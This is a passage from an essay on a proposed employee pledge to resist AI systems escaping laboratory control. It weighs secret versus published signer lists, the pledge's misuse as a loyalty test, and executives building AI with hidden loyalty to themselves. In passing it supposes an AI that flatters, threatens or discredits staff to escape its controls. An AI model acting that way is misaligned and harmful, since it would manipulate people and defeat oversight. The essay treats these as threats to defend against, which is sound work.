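If the signers' names were published, an AI could see who had promised to resist it and choose whom to flatter, threaten or discredit. Publication would add less to this risk than it might seem, because an AI inside a company could probably learn from the staff directory who had dangerous access, whether or not they had signed anything.

The list might do more harm by revealing who had refused. Anyone who knew the names of the 200 insiders and the 150 signers could work out which 50 had not signed, and would have reason to approach them first. The roll-call votes on Louis XVI similarly showed each side whom to suspect.

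It would be safer for the panel to verify the names, keep them on paper, and publish only how many people at each company had signed. The organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" offered signers something similar. Signers would feel less pressure than if their promise were public, but they could restore some of it by telling a few colleagues in person, who would then know if they broke the promise. The panel should combine the counts for small companies, since publishing that nine out of ten people had signed would expose the tenth.

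### A loyalty test

The pledge could also do harm without any AI involved. A manager might promote only those who signed it. A government might treat critics of its AI policy as allies of the AI systems, or require foreigners to take the pledge before working in a laboratory. People who think AI systems may be able to suffer would be especially easy to accuse of this disloyalty. The English republic used its Engagement as a loyalty test, and at Argos suspicion of a plot ended in mass killing.

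Secrecy would also help with this, because an employer can't reward people for signing if it can't find out who has signed. The panel should refuse to confirm a signature to any employer or official, and should treat a demand for confirmation as grounds for suspending the pledge at that workplace. It should consider only evidence that someone committed one of the listed acts, never evidence about their opinions.

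A promise of loyalty to a company would be dangerous if the company's leaders were misusing the AI. Forethought worries that a chief executive could have AI systems built with a hidden loyalty to him alone. Engineers who had sworn to protect their employer's control of its systems might then feel bound to help him. The draft therefore also forbids helping "anyone using" an AI to escape its controls, and an employer's order is no excuse.

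These protections could fail. Colleagues may guess who has not signed, and a determined government could seize the register or impose its own compulsory pledge. A forced signature would reveal as little about a person's loyalty as Mau Mau's forced oaths did, and people with doubts would learn to hide them. If a laboratory cannot keep the pledge voluntary, it would do better to drop it and work on making sure that no single employee could give an AI what it needed.
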